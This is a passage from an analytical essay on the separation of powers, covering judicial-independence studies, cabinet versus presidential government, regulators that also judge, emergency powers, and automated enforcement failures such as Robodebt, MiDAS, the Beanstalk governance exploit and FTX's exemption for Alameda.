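Studies of auditors and local courts cover much less than a whole constitution. *Judicial Checks and Balances* (La Porta, López-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2004) compared constitutional rules in 71 countries. Both judicial independence and constitutional review, which lets courts strike down laws, were associated with greater freedom. An earlier version, *The Guarantees of Freedom* (2002), reported that judicial independence strongly predicted economic freedom and less strongly predicted political freedom, while constitutional review, the American-style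 form of checks and balances, predicted political but not economic freedom.

The causation could easily run the other way. A government that already respects property has little to fear from independent judges, and a ruler who intends to seize land has good reason to remove them first. Something else could also produce both independent courts and secure property. Many of the countries with English-style courts are former British colonies, which share much besides their courts. Researchers can control for some of these differences, but 71 countries are too few to control for all of them.

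Formal rules are also a poor guide to how courts behave. A measure that scored courts higher for longer judicial terms would have rated Hungary's constitutional court as more independent, or equally so, after Fidesz filled it with judges it had chosen.

In 2003, the economists Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt measured formal and actual judicial independence separately. For formal independence, they used legal rules, such as how long judges serve and who appoints them. For actual independence, they asked experts in each country what had happened in practice, including how long judges had stayed in office. Across 57 countries, formal independence had no clear connection with economic growth, while actual independence went with faster growth.

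This resembles the central bank findings for developing countries, but reverse causation is a greater problem for actual independence than for formal independence, because practice can change with the economy while a constitution may stay the same for decades. One of Feld and Voigt's questions was whether judges' pay had kept up with prices. In a country whose economy is collapsing, it probably hasn't, so low growth could produce a low independence score.

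Many other measures rely on opinion. Some surveys, for example, ask business executives how independent they think their country's courts are. If two countries had identical courts but one was booming and the other was in recession, executives in the booming country might feel better about all their institutions and rate the courts 6 out of 7, while executives in the other rated them 4. A researcher would then find that court independence is correlated with growth, even though the courts did not differ.

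Counting events, as the central bank studies did with governors' dismissals, is more objective. But if no judges are dismissed from a court, they may be well protected, or they may be so obedient that the government never needs to dismiss one.

### Gaps in the evidence

These studies run from the best at isolating cause to the worst:

| Study | What decided who got the change | Sample | What it separated |
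|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | A lottery | 473 plants | Auditors from the plants they inspect |
| Vannutelli | When the previous auditor's term ended | 5,603 municipalities | Auditors from the mayors they check |
| Mehmood | When judges turned 62 | 64 benches | The choice of judges from the president |
| Liu and colleagues | The order in which China extended the reform | Civil lawsuits across China | Courts' money and staff from local governments |
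| La Porta and colleagues | Nothing, as the countries already differed | 71 countries | Courts from the other branches, on paper |

The better studies all concern people who inspect or judge. They support Coke's complaint about the College of Physicians much more than Locke's argument for keeping lawmakers out of enforcement. None of the studies examined moving rule-setting or distribution to a separate body, or separating all four functions.

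The effects may also be smaller elsewhere. Gujarat's regulator, auditors and factories all agreed before the trial that the old audits were unreliable, and in Italy the gains were largest where mayors had been most likely to control their auditors. An institution that already works fairly well has less to gain, but would still have to pay for the extra inspectors and accept the delays. Duflo and colleagues are unusual in comparing costs with benefits. They tentatively put the cost of their scheme at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

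Adding up the results of separate studies would not show the effect of full separation, because the effect of one reform may depend on another. Gujarat's honest audits reduced pollution only where the regulator was willing to punish. If the factory owners had controlled the regulator, the same audits might have achieved nothing. But if one independent body already stops most abuses, a second may add little.

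A trial could test whether a separate enforcer and a separate tribunal make each other more useful by dividing similar institutions into four groups. One group would get a separate enforcer, another a separate tribunal, a third both and the last neither. The trial would then check whether having both achieved more than the sum of the two separate effects. Testing every arrangement would be much harder, because there are 15 ways to distribute four functions among one or more bodies. Duflo and colleagues thought that 473 plants were too few even to test the parts of their own package separately.

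States are unlikely to let their constitutions be assigned at random. Online communities, student societies and groups of AI agents are easier to study in large numbers, but their members usually have much less to lose than a factory owner or a prisoner. People who behave well when a few dollars are at stake may find ways around the same rules when they could gain or lose a fortune.

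## When does combining powers work better?

The studies of auditors and judges do not settle whether rule-setting and enforcement need to be separate. In Canada, Germany, Japan and many other stable, free countries, the leaders of the majority in parliament also run the government. Many regulators combine even more powers by writing rules, prosecuting people for breaking them and judging the cases.

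### Cabinet government

Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist, thought Montesquieu was wrong to take Britain as his model of separated powers. In *The Cabinet*, the first chapter of *The English Constitution* (1867), he wrote that the British system worked because of the "nearly complete fusion" of its executive and legislative powers. Parliament chooses the cabinet, mostly from its own members, and can dismiss it. The cabinet can dissolve parliament and appeal to the voters. A serious disagreement between them therefore ends quickly, in a new government or an election.

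In the United States, by contrast, a Treasury secretary who wanted a tax had to persuade a committee chairman, who had to persuade the committee, which had to persuade the House. Bagehot wrote that "the tax-imposers are sure to quarrel with the tax-requirers," and if the money ran short, nobody could tell whom to blame. Persson and colleagues favor this quarrel because it gives one body a reason to stop another from taking too much. Which view is right depends on whether a country has more to fear from greedy officials or from a government that cannot pay its bills. In autumn 2025, much of the American government closed for 43 days because Congress had not agreed on its funding. A prime minister who cannot pass a budget normally has to resign or call an election.

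Bagehot also valued Parliament's power to change leaders in an emergency. When the Crimean War went badly, Parliament replaced the cautious Lord Aberdeen with Lord Palmerston. As people said at the time, "We turned out the Quaker, and put in the pugilist." In May 1940 Neville Chamberlain won a vote on his conduct of the war, but so many of his own side withheld their support that Winston Churchill replaced him two days later. Americans had no similar way to replace James Buchanan in the winter of 1860–61, when seven states left the Union. His successor had already won the election, but Buchanan served out his term. A fixed term can also protect a good leader through a bad year, however, and a parliament might well have dismissed Abraham Lincoln after the defeats of 1862.

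### Do separate mandates bring down democracies?

The political scientist Juan Linz argued in the 1980s that separating the executive from the legislature makes democracies more likely to collapse. Voters elect both the president and the legislature, so each can claim to speak for the people, and no democratic principle determines which should prevail. A president who does not need the legislature's support to stay in office has little reason to form a coalition. If the two deadlock, nobody can call an early election to resolve it, and one side may turn to the army.

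Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970 with 36% of the vote and faced a hostile Congress. By 1973 his opponents had a majority, but not the two-thirds of the Senate they needed to remove him. In a parliamentary system, that majority could have dismissed him by an ordinary vote. Instead, the army overthrew him that September and ruled for more than 16 years.

Presidential democracies have shorter lives than parliamentary ones. *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (Cheibub, 2007) covers every democracy that existed between 1946 and 2002. On average, 4.16% of presidential democracies collapsed each year, compared with 1.71% of parliamentary ones. At those rates, a presidential democracy has an expected life of 24 years and a parliamentary one 58 years. A new presidential democracy has a 43% chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 71% for a parliamentary one.

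But Cheibub thinks the difference arises because presidential systems tend to exist in countries where the army has ruled before and is likely to do so again, not because of presidential government itself. Presidents formed coalitions more often than Linz's theory predicts, and those without a majority got their laws passed about as well as majority coalitions did.

An example shows how this could account for the gap. Suppose a democracy has a 5% chance of collapsing each year if it follows military rule and a 1% chance if it does not. If four-fifths of presidential democracies follow military rule, but only one-fifth of parliamentary ones do, their average yearly rates of collapse will be 4.2% and 1.8% respectively. These are close to the real figures, even though the form of government has no effect in the example.

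An earlier study that Cheibub co-wrote, covering 1950 to 1990, had reached a different result. Cheibub and Limongi report that it found presidential democracies collapsed sooner even among countries that had emerged from the same kind of dictatorship. The answer seems to depend on the years and countries studied, so Linz's theory is neither proved nor refuted.

Parliamentary government can fail too. Donald Horowitz, one of Linz's critics, pointed to Nigeria, where a party based in the north came to dominate the federal parliament after independence, and the army seized power in 1966. In his reply, Linz (1990) admitted that he had not considered the many varieties of parliamentary government. Still, parliamentary democracies have lasted at least as long as presidential ones, which is enough for defenders of combining powers even if Linz was wrong about presidents.

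### Adding watchdogs to a parliament

Hungary is a harder case for supporters of combined powers, because its parliamentary system let one party, Fidesz, rewrite the constitution. Carolan notes in *Revitalising the social foundations of the separation of powers?* that Fidesz carefully followed legal forms in doing so. The European Commission successfully challenged the lower retirement age for judges as age discrimination, but it later had to accept that the judiciary Fidesz had remade complied with European law.

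Ackerman (2000), in *The New Separation of Powers*, proposes keeping the link between parliament and cabinet but adding independent bodies to constrain both. He calls this "constrained parliamentarianism" and takes post-war Germany and Japan as models. A written constitution and a court limit what the majority can do, and a second chamber can delay or block some laws but can't bring down the government.

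Ackerman would add an "integrity branch" to investigate corruption. He doesn't trust elected politicians with this job, because even those who take no bribes may benefit from a slush fund that holds their coalition together. The investigators would have high salaries that parliament could not cut, and their career path would never place them under someone they had investigated. The constitution would reserve a minimum share of government revenue for the branch, so that politicians could not respond to an investigation by dismissing most of the staff.

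The best-known successes are the anti-corruption agencies of Hong Kong and Singapore. Ackerman admits that these are awkward examples, because both places were autocracies at the time and the agencies reported to the ruler. He also worries that an integrity branch with too wide a remit would disrupt elected governments and become a tempting target for political vendettas. Protecting its pay and budget would not have been enough to keep it independent in Hungary, where the governing party chose who ran the supposedly independent bodies. Even in South Africa, where appointing the Public Protector needs 60% of parliament, one holder of the office was an effective watchdog and the next was a poor one.

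Independent bodies can make a fused government safer without blocking its decisions. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government in Britain announced £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official economic forecaster. Alarmed investors sold British government bonds, and Truss's party forced her out after 49 days as prime minister. A 2024 law lets the forecaster publish its own assessment if a government tries this again, but ministers remain free to cut taxes.

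### Regulators who also judge

Even courts and parliaments combine some functions. Kavanagh points out in *The Constitutional Separation of Powers* that courts write rules of procedure and parliaments judge people for contempt. She would give each task to the body best equipped for it, rather than limit each branch to a single function, and would put special weight on keeping the courts independent.

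James Landis, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the 1930s, made a similar case for regulators in *The Administrative Process* (1938). He thought that legislators and judges dealt with an industry too rarely to understand it. A regulator that works only on that industry can use what it learns from inspections to write rules, and what it learns from cases to revise them. He wrote that nobody would organise a private company on Montesquieu's lines, and he saw no reason to organise the supervision of an industry that way.

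One answer is that customers and investors can leave a badly run company, whereas a firm can't choose another regulator. Landis himself became less confident, and in a 1960 report for President-elect Kennedy he complained of long delays, poor appointments and private contacts between regulators and companies. The Federal Power Commission had said it would need 13 years to clear its backlog of natural gas cases. Even experts can be slow, and they can grow too close to the industry they regulate, as the offshore drilling regulators did.

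Congress had meanwhile tried to keep the expertise and reduce the bias. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide it or supervise the official who does. The officials who hear cases, now called administrative law judges, can't discuss disputed facts privately with either side. But these rules don't apply to the agency's heads. Commissioners who vote to prosecute someone can later hear that person's appeal, and may be reluctant to admit that they were wrong to bring the case.

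The Supreme Court accepted such combinations in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). A doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee objected that the state board investigating him would also decide whether to suspend his licence. The Court ruled unanimously that this was not unfair in itself. It presumed that the board's members were honest, and noted that judges often approve an arrest warrant and then preside over the trial. It would have ruled differently if the members had stood to gain money from the decision, which was one of Coke's objections to the College of Physicians. But it was much less worried than Coke about judges who had already accused the defendant.

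Zhang (2024) argues in *Separation of Structures* that an agency's design can make up for combining functions. A commission with several members, for example, may deliberate more carefully than a single director. This argument is weaker now that an American president can dismiss the members of most commissions at will.

### The SEC's own judges

In 2010 Congress let the SEC seek fines from almost anyone before its own administrative law judges, who sit without a jury. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that since the change the SEC had won 90% of its contested cases before these judges, but only 69% in federal court. Critics took this as evidence of bias.

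The law professor Urska Velikonja examined cases from 2007 to 2015 and found that the mix of cases explained much of the gap between the SEC's win rates before its own judges and in court. Many of the in-house cases were very simple, such as those against companies that had stopped filing their accounts. Suppose the SEC wins 98% of simple cases and 65% of hard ones in either venue. If three-quarters of its in-house cases are simple, but only one in eight of its court cases is, it will win 90% in-house and 69% in court without any bias.

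This weakens the critics' evidence but doesn't prove that the judges were fair. The SEC chose where to bring each case. If it took its weaker cases to its own judges, winning them as often as it won stronger cases in court could be a sign of bias. The internal separation also broke down at times. In 2022 the SEC admitted that enforcement staff had been able to read confidential memos written for the commissioners who would decide the cases, and the next year it dismissed 42 pending cases.

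The Supreme Court settled part of the dispute in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) without deciding whether the judges were biased. The SEC had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for fraud. The Court held, 6 to 3, that he had a right to a jury because the fine was a punishment and the charge closely resembled fraud in the ordinary courts. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling threatened more than 200 laws that let agencies impose fines.

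The effect has been narrower so far. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), the Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, keep issuing fines without a jury. The FCC had fined AT&T $57 million and Verizon $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. The Court ruled 8–1 that the companies had not been required to pay. If they had not paid, the FCC could not have charged interest or held the unpaid fine against them in other proceedings. To collect the money, the Department of Justice would have had to sue and prove its whole case again to a jury.

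This arrangement keeps the regulator's expertise at the start of a case and gives an independent jury the final decision. It may also weaken enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes that companies may now refuse payment more often, and that the Department of Justice could decline to sue because it has other priorities. A regulator would then depend on prosecutors who may know little about the industry it regulates.

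Slow enforcement can do more harm to workers than to phone companies, because seasonal workers may have gone home long before a jury could hear their case. The Labor Department's judges ordered Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm that employed foreign seasonal workers, to pay about half a million dollars. An appeals court ruled in 2025 that the department couldn't do this, and the Supreme Court agreed in April 2026 to hear the case (Bloomberg Tax's *Justices to Review DOL Agency Judges' Power Over Work Visas*, 2026). The farm's lawyers object that the department's employees act "as prosecutor, judge, and jury" (Institute for Justice's *Supreme Court to Hear Family Farm's Case Challenging Agency Court*, 2026). Oliai worries in *Aftershocks of Jarkesy an Omen for Agency Adjudication* that the department may no longer be able to protect workers' rights.

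### Emergencies

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, go much further in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). They argue that legislatures and courts, unable to keep up with a modern crisis, hand broad powers to the executive and seldom take them back. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorised the use of force within a week. In the financial crisis of 2008, it approved a $700 billion rescue two weeks after the government asked for it. Huq (2018), in *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, quotes their claim that the separation of powers has "collapsed" because Madison was wrong to expect officials to defend their own institutions. They think politics is now the main restraint on presidents, who need public support and must face elections.

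South Korea tested this claim on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within about three hours, 190 of its 300 members had got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution requires a president to obey such a vote, and Yoon lifted martial law before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later. The law gave his opponents a quick way to end martial law, but it also mattered that crowds and parliamentary staff slowed the soldiers, many of whom were reluctant to use force.

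American law makes this much harder. In 1976 Congress gave itself the power to end a national emergency without the president's signature, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled out such legislative vetoes. Carolan uses the decision to show how strict separation can strengthen the executive. Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency over the president's veto, and it fell short when it tried to end Trump's border wall emergency in 2019.

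Trump's emergency tariffs give Posner and Vermeule more support. The Supreme Court took about a year to strike them down, and Trump replaced them within days. But the law he used for the new tariffs limited their size and duration, so legal limits still mattered. Political restraint is also weaker in a president's second term, and voters may not object to emergency powers that harm only an unpopular minority. Political restraint also depends on elections, which depend on legal rules that a president can't suspend.

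### When combination did least harm

The power to remove a ruler quickly can sometimes replace a second body. The ruler in the earlier example could take a budget of 100 and valued staying in office at 40. Voters had to tolerate rents of 60 because they could punish the ruler only after the whole budget was gone. If the money arrives in monthly instalments and parliament can dismiss the ruler at the end of any month, the ruler can take only about 8 before losing an office worth 40, and so has no reason to steal. This works only if parliament notices the theft and wants to stop it. Conservative MPs removed Truss because they feared losing their seats, whereas Fidesz's members had little reason to remove Orbán.

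Outside courts also make combining powers safer if they can examine the facts for themselves. A jury in an FCC case considers the facts afresh, while judges who review a regulator's decision on appeal usually defer to its findings of fact. The Post Office's victims had independent judges and juries, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence that would have cleared them.

Combining powers makes most sense for small matters. The Premier League can reasonably let its Board both charge and fine a club for a minor breach, because the league caps the fine and convening an independent commission takes time and money. This argument is weaker for a city's parking tickets, because a fine that a football club would barely notice can ruin someone who is poor. In Ferguson, an unpaid parking fine could lead to jail, so an independent judge needs to decide whether a city can jail someone for not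 paying even a small fine.

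## What changes when software applies the rules?

In Ferguson, an officer chose whether to write a parking ticket, a clerk processed it and a judge could cancel it. A city can now replace all three with cameras and a program that reads number plates, issues fines and collects the money. Whoever writes the program has to decide in advance how long a car may stop, what to do if the plate is unreadable, and whether drivers must pay if they stopped to let an ambulance pass. The programmer therefore sets the detailed rule, enforces it and decides the hard cases.

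Using software to apply the rules removes some of the protection that comes from dividing the work. An officer told to fine every driver who makes way for an ambulance might refuse, withholding the kind of second consent that Sunstein values, but a program will issue the fine every time. It can also take the money immediately, so the driver has no chance to object between the stages that Waldron describes.

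Errors also affect more people when software applies the rules. Suppose an official who has misread a law decides 50 cases a month, and an appeal corrects the misreading after six months. The mistake affects 300 people. If software decides 50,000 cases a month, the same mistake affects 300,000. Copies of a program all make the same mistake, unlike a thousand officials, who would make different ones.

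Software also has advantages over officials. It can't take a bribe, and it applies the same rules to the mayor's cousin as to anyone else unless somebody has programmed an exception. A legislature that distrusts its officials might reasonably prefer a program, provided the legislators know what the program does.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used software to find and recover welfare benefits it thought it had overpaid, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software followed a fixed formula, unlike newer AI systems that can exercise some discretion. Benefits depended on a person's fortnightly earnings, but the software used tax records that showed income over a longer period, often a whole year. It divided this income equally among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

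Suppose that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman works for the first half of the year and earns $1,600 in each of 13 fortnights. She then becomes a student, earns nothing and claims the benefit for the other 13. She reports all this honestly and owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt:

1. Her income for the year is 13 × $1,600 = $20,800.
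2. Spread over 26 fortnights, this is $800 a fortnight.
3. Someone who earned $800 would lose 0.5 × ($800 − $100) = $350 of the benefit.
4. She claimed for 13 fortnights, so the supposed overpayment is 13 × $350 = $4,550.

The department's 10% penalty would bring her debt to $5,005.

Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes a similar case. The welfare agency, Centrelink, decided that Deanna Amato owed $2,754 and sent eight letters to an address she had left. She found out about the debt when the agency took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. After she sued, Centrelink asked her former employer and bank what she had actually earned, and found that it had overpaid her by $1.48.

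Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but few people on benefits do. According to a summary published by Austaxpolicy of an analysis for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, the share of recipients with earnings whose incomes were stable over the year ranged from less than 3% of those on youth payments to 5–10% of those on parenting payments.

Robodebt also shifted the burden of proof. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that staff had previously examined the most suspicious cases by hand and often asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the software sent people letters telling them to explain the difference. Some needed payslips from years earlier to do so. If people didn't reply, or couldn't produce enough payslips and bank statements, the software treated the averaged figure as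 their real income and sent a debt notice. The government could then seize their tax refunds, reduce their current benefits or send debt collectors.

The law required the department to use each fortnight's actual income except in very rare cases, and its own lawyers had advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. By applying the averaging formula anyway, the department changed the law without parliament's consent, and by treating people's silence as proof of a debt, it decided cases without a judge. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

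### Why tribunal rulings did not stop it

People who received these demands could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department. Kyrou counts 431 first-stage decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted it. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the software kept applying the same formula to everyone else. There was about one decision against the department for every thousand people who received an unlawful demand.

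The department could also keep the rulings out of public view by not challenging them. The tribunal heard first-stage appeals in private and did not publish its decisions, but a challenge would have led to a second-stage decision, which would usually have become public. In May 2018 an internal recommendation opposed a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, but didn't mention it to the tribunal in later cases. It justified continuing to use averaging by noting that some tribunal members had accepted it.

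The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, looked into Robodebt in 2017 and found that it was operating within the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that a senior official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also finds that another official, Mark Withnell, misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. It clears four other people of corruption. Officials deceived people who might have stopped Robodebt, so the software was not solely to blame. As with the Post Office's Horizon system, the people who enforced the rules controlled the evidence that an outsider needed.

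The scheme ended only after the government's own Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government conceded Amato's case two months later. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show that about four-fifths of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews came after the start of 2017. Carney's ruling could have prevented most of these reviews if it had applied to the whole program and not just to one person.

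A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that have important legal or policy consequences, and it can make a department attend a hearing. Its president can send a recurring problem to a senior panel, whose decisions most other members must take into account in similar cases. Kyrou, who was president of the old tribunal when he wrote, thinks a tribunal with these powers would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017. He admits a department could still avoid a ruling by settling the case. Even a published ruling doesn't change a program, so the tribunal would be a stronger check if it could suspend an automated scheme while it considered whether the method was lawful.

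Paying compensation has taken much longer than issuing the debts did. The government refunded the money and paid $112 million in a first settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that a court approved another $475 million on 23 June 2026 and that the lawyers expected to begin payments between October 2026 and March 2027.

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a system called MiDAS, which flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of those it reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS ran for nearly two years without active human oversight and often accused people on incomplete information because of a fault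 in importing data.

In a fuller review in 2017, the agency found errors in 85% of the cases that the computer had decided alone and 44% of those in which a person had some part. Human involvement probably helped, although people may have handled different kinds of cases. Even so, having a person somewhere in the process was not enough to prevent frequent errors.

### Beanstalk's borrowed majority

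Robodebt's officials could have switched off their software, but some online organisations try to make this impossible with theirs. They keep their money on a blockchain, a shared record maintained by many computers, and control it through smart contracts, programs that run automatically when set conditions are met. Members vote and the program carries out the result, so no treasurer can refuse to pay or steal the funds.

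In outline, Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar and gave votes to people who deposited money. Halborn explains that its emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect after 24 hours without the usual process. To reach two-thirds, a newcomer needs twice as many votes as everyone else combined. Getting that many would normally be very expensive, but Beanstalk counted whatever votes a person had at the time, so a newcomer could get them with a huge sum borrowed for only a moment.

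A flash loan is a loan that the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction fails, so the lender takes almost no risk and needs no security. On 17 April 2022, a day after submitting a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets, an attacker borrowed more than $1 billion in this way. One transaction then performed all the functions of government:

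| Step in the transaction | Function |
|---|---|
| The attacker deposited the borrowed money and voted for the proposal | Rule-setting |
| The program checked only whether the proposal had two-thirds of the votes | Dispute resolution |
| The program carried out the proposal | Enforcement |
| Beanstalk's assets moved to the attacker | Distribution |

The Beanstalk Farms attacker repaid the flash loan before the transaction ended. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* points out that the code ran exactly as written. An official who had to approve the transfer would presumably have asked why a stranger should receive the whole treasury.

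The 24-hour delay gave little protection because it came before the vote. Members could have read the proposal during that day, but the attacker didn't yet have the votes to pass it. Once the attacker had the loan, the vote and the transfer took place together. Locke wanted legislators to live under the laws they made, and shareholders who vote for a bad policy normally suffer when their shares lose value. Beanstalk's attacker, however, held a majority for only one transaction and had no reason to care what happened to the organisation afterwards.

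### FTX's exemption for its owner

FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, let customers borrow from one another and used software to sell a borrower's security if its value fell too close to the size of the loan. For example, if a customer borrowed $80 against digital currency worth $100 and the currency fell to $90, the software would sell it, repay the lenders and return the remaining $10. FTX called this automatic liquidation and advertised it as a way to protect customers from each other's losses.

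The rule did not apply to Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, also mostly owned. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) alleges that he had FTX's code changed to let Alameda's account go below zero, which no other customer could do. He then repeatedly raised the limit until Alameda could borrow tens of billions of dollars, and in May 2020 he had Alameda exempted from automatic liquidation. In the example above, if the security fell to $50 and the software did not sell it, the lenders would lose $30.

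Alameda also held customers' money directly. Many customers who thought they were sending dollars to FTX were paying into bank accounts that Alameda controlled, some of them in the name of a subsidiary whose website didn't mention Alameda. FTX recorded the resulting debt in an internal account called "fiat@ftx.com", much as Leeson had used account 88888 at Barings. In 2022 staff moved Alameda's share, more than $8 billion, to a different account, and the software automatically began charging interest on it. Bankman-Fried then had the debt moved to an account that was not charged interest and had no obvious link to Alameda.

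The same few people controlled both FTX and Alameda. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) alleges that FTX's technology chief, Gary Wang, helped write Alameda's exemptions at Bankman-Fried's direction and owned 10% of Alameda. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, said publicly that it received no special treatment. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with more than $8 billion of customers' assets missing. Wang and Ellison pleaded guilty to fraud, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023.

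Unlike Robodebt, which applied a bad rule to almost everyone, FTX applied a good rule but exempted Alameda, its owner's other firm. Better code would not have solved this problem, because Bankman-Fried could have ordered another exception. An independent firm holding the deposits could have refused to send them to Alameda, whatever FTX's software allowed.

### Tests and delays

Because a program repeats its mistakes, a small test can reveal them before they do much harm. If 93% of MiDAS's decisions were wrong, an independent body that checked 20 at random should have found about 19 errors. Even at a 5% error rate, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one mistake. Such tests can catch errors that appeals miss, because many people, like Amato, don't know they have anything to appeal.

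Random tests would probably have missed FTX's exemption, because it applied to only one customer. To find such an exemption, an inspector has to read the code and check that it is the version in use. Beanstalk had paid for an audit, but Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that, according to the auditor, the exploited code differed from the code it had examined. Beanstalk's developers disputed this.

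Organisations that use smart contracts can make the program wait a few days before it carries out a decision members have voted for. This gives members time to withdraw their money, or gives a separate body time to cancel a fraudulent proposal. A body that can only cancel proposals can block useful decisions, but it can't take the money. If it can also rewrite the program, members have to trust it much more.

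A delay helps only if somebody is watching. It is also dangerous when an organisation must act quickly, for example to repair a fault that thieves are already exploiting, which is why emergency procedures like Beanstalk's exist. One compromise is to let a small group stop payments immediately but require a longer process to move any money.

The effect of a delay also depends on what happens if nobody responds. Robodebt gave people time to answer its letters, but those who did nothing ended up in debt. The scheme would have been much safer if each claim had lapsed unless an official produced evidence of the person's fortnightly earnings.

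### Optimism's two houses

Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, tried to prevent capture by having two houses. Voting power in its Token House depends on how many of the network's tokens a person holds, so a few rich holders can dominate it. Members of the Citizens' House had one vote each, and Optimism's *Citizens House* lists preventing capture of the Token House among its aims.

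Under the rules in Optimism's *Special Voting Cycle Roundup#39b*, from July 2025, the Citizens' House had a week to veto any software upgrade that the Token House approved. Optimism recorded how many votes each person had when voting opened. This would have defeated Beanstalk's attacker, whose votes existed only during the final transaction. Two upgrades passed under a later version of the process, according to Optimism's *Guide to Season 9*. Two upgrades are too few to tell whether the second house improved any decisions.

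Critics doubted that either house had much power. getty.gfxlabs.eth complained in *Petition* that neither could execute code, and that both relied on the Optimism Foundation, which oversees the project, even to create proposals. Giving each person one vote is also hard online, because anyone can open several accounts. Somebody has to decide who counts as a member, and whoever does so can influence the result.

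In 2026 the Foundation suspended the Citizens' House indefinitely. Optimism's *Governance Update #12* explains that participation was low and falling, and that the network now served mainly large businesses, which could refuse upgrades or run the software themselves. The Foundation also planned to ask voters to let it manage the treasury. A business that can easily leave may not need a vote, but this doesn't help smaller users who can't leave as easily. Since the Foundation could suspend the Citizens' House on its own, the house can't have been much of a check on it.

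### Outside adjudicators

Social networks use software to remove far more posts than any court could review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board that began work in 2020. According to Dawn, the Board reviews a selection of users' appeals. Its ruling on a post binds Meta, but its recommendations about Meta's general rules do not. Meta funds the Board through a trust, so it can't cut members' pay in response to a ruling it dislikes, although the trust may eventually need more money from Meta.

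The Oversight Board's recommendations matter more than its rulings, because correcting one post leaves the software that removed it unchanged. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that Meta had implemented or made progress on 74% of more than 300 recommendations. That figure includes unfinished work, but the Board counts a change as done only after Meta proves it has implemented it. Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (March 2026) says that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations. According to Particle.news, the Board also planned a 2026 trial of reviewing decisions to ban or restrict accounts.

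European Union law also lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. Platforms have to cooperate with these bodies but don't have to accept their decisions. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) says it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases where it could see the content. Its previous report put this at more than three-quarters, but TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* notes that the figure included cases the user won because the platform hadn't sent the content.

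People are more likely to appeal against a bad decision, so the 59% figure doesn't show that platforms get most of their decisions wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and is wrong about 5% of them, or 50,000. If people appeal 10,000 of the wrong removals and 7,000 of the correct ones, a perfect adjudicator would overturn 59% of the appeals, and the other 40,000 mistakes would remain.

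Meta can also make large changes without asking the Board first. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace its professional fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users. The Board had no power to reverse the decision. In April it criticised Meta for acting "hastily" and recommended that the company study how well the new system worked, according to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*.

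## What would AI do to the checks inside a government?

AI agents, which plan and take actions with little step-by-step direction, could replace many senior officials, whereas a program that issues parking fines replaces a few junior ones. Replacing senior officials might save money and shorten queues, but governments also rely on officials to refuse, delay or report bad orders.

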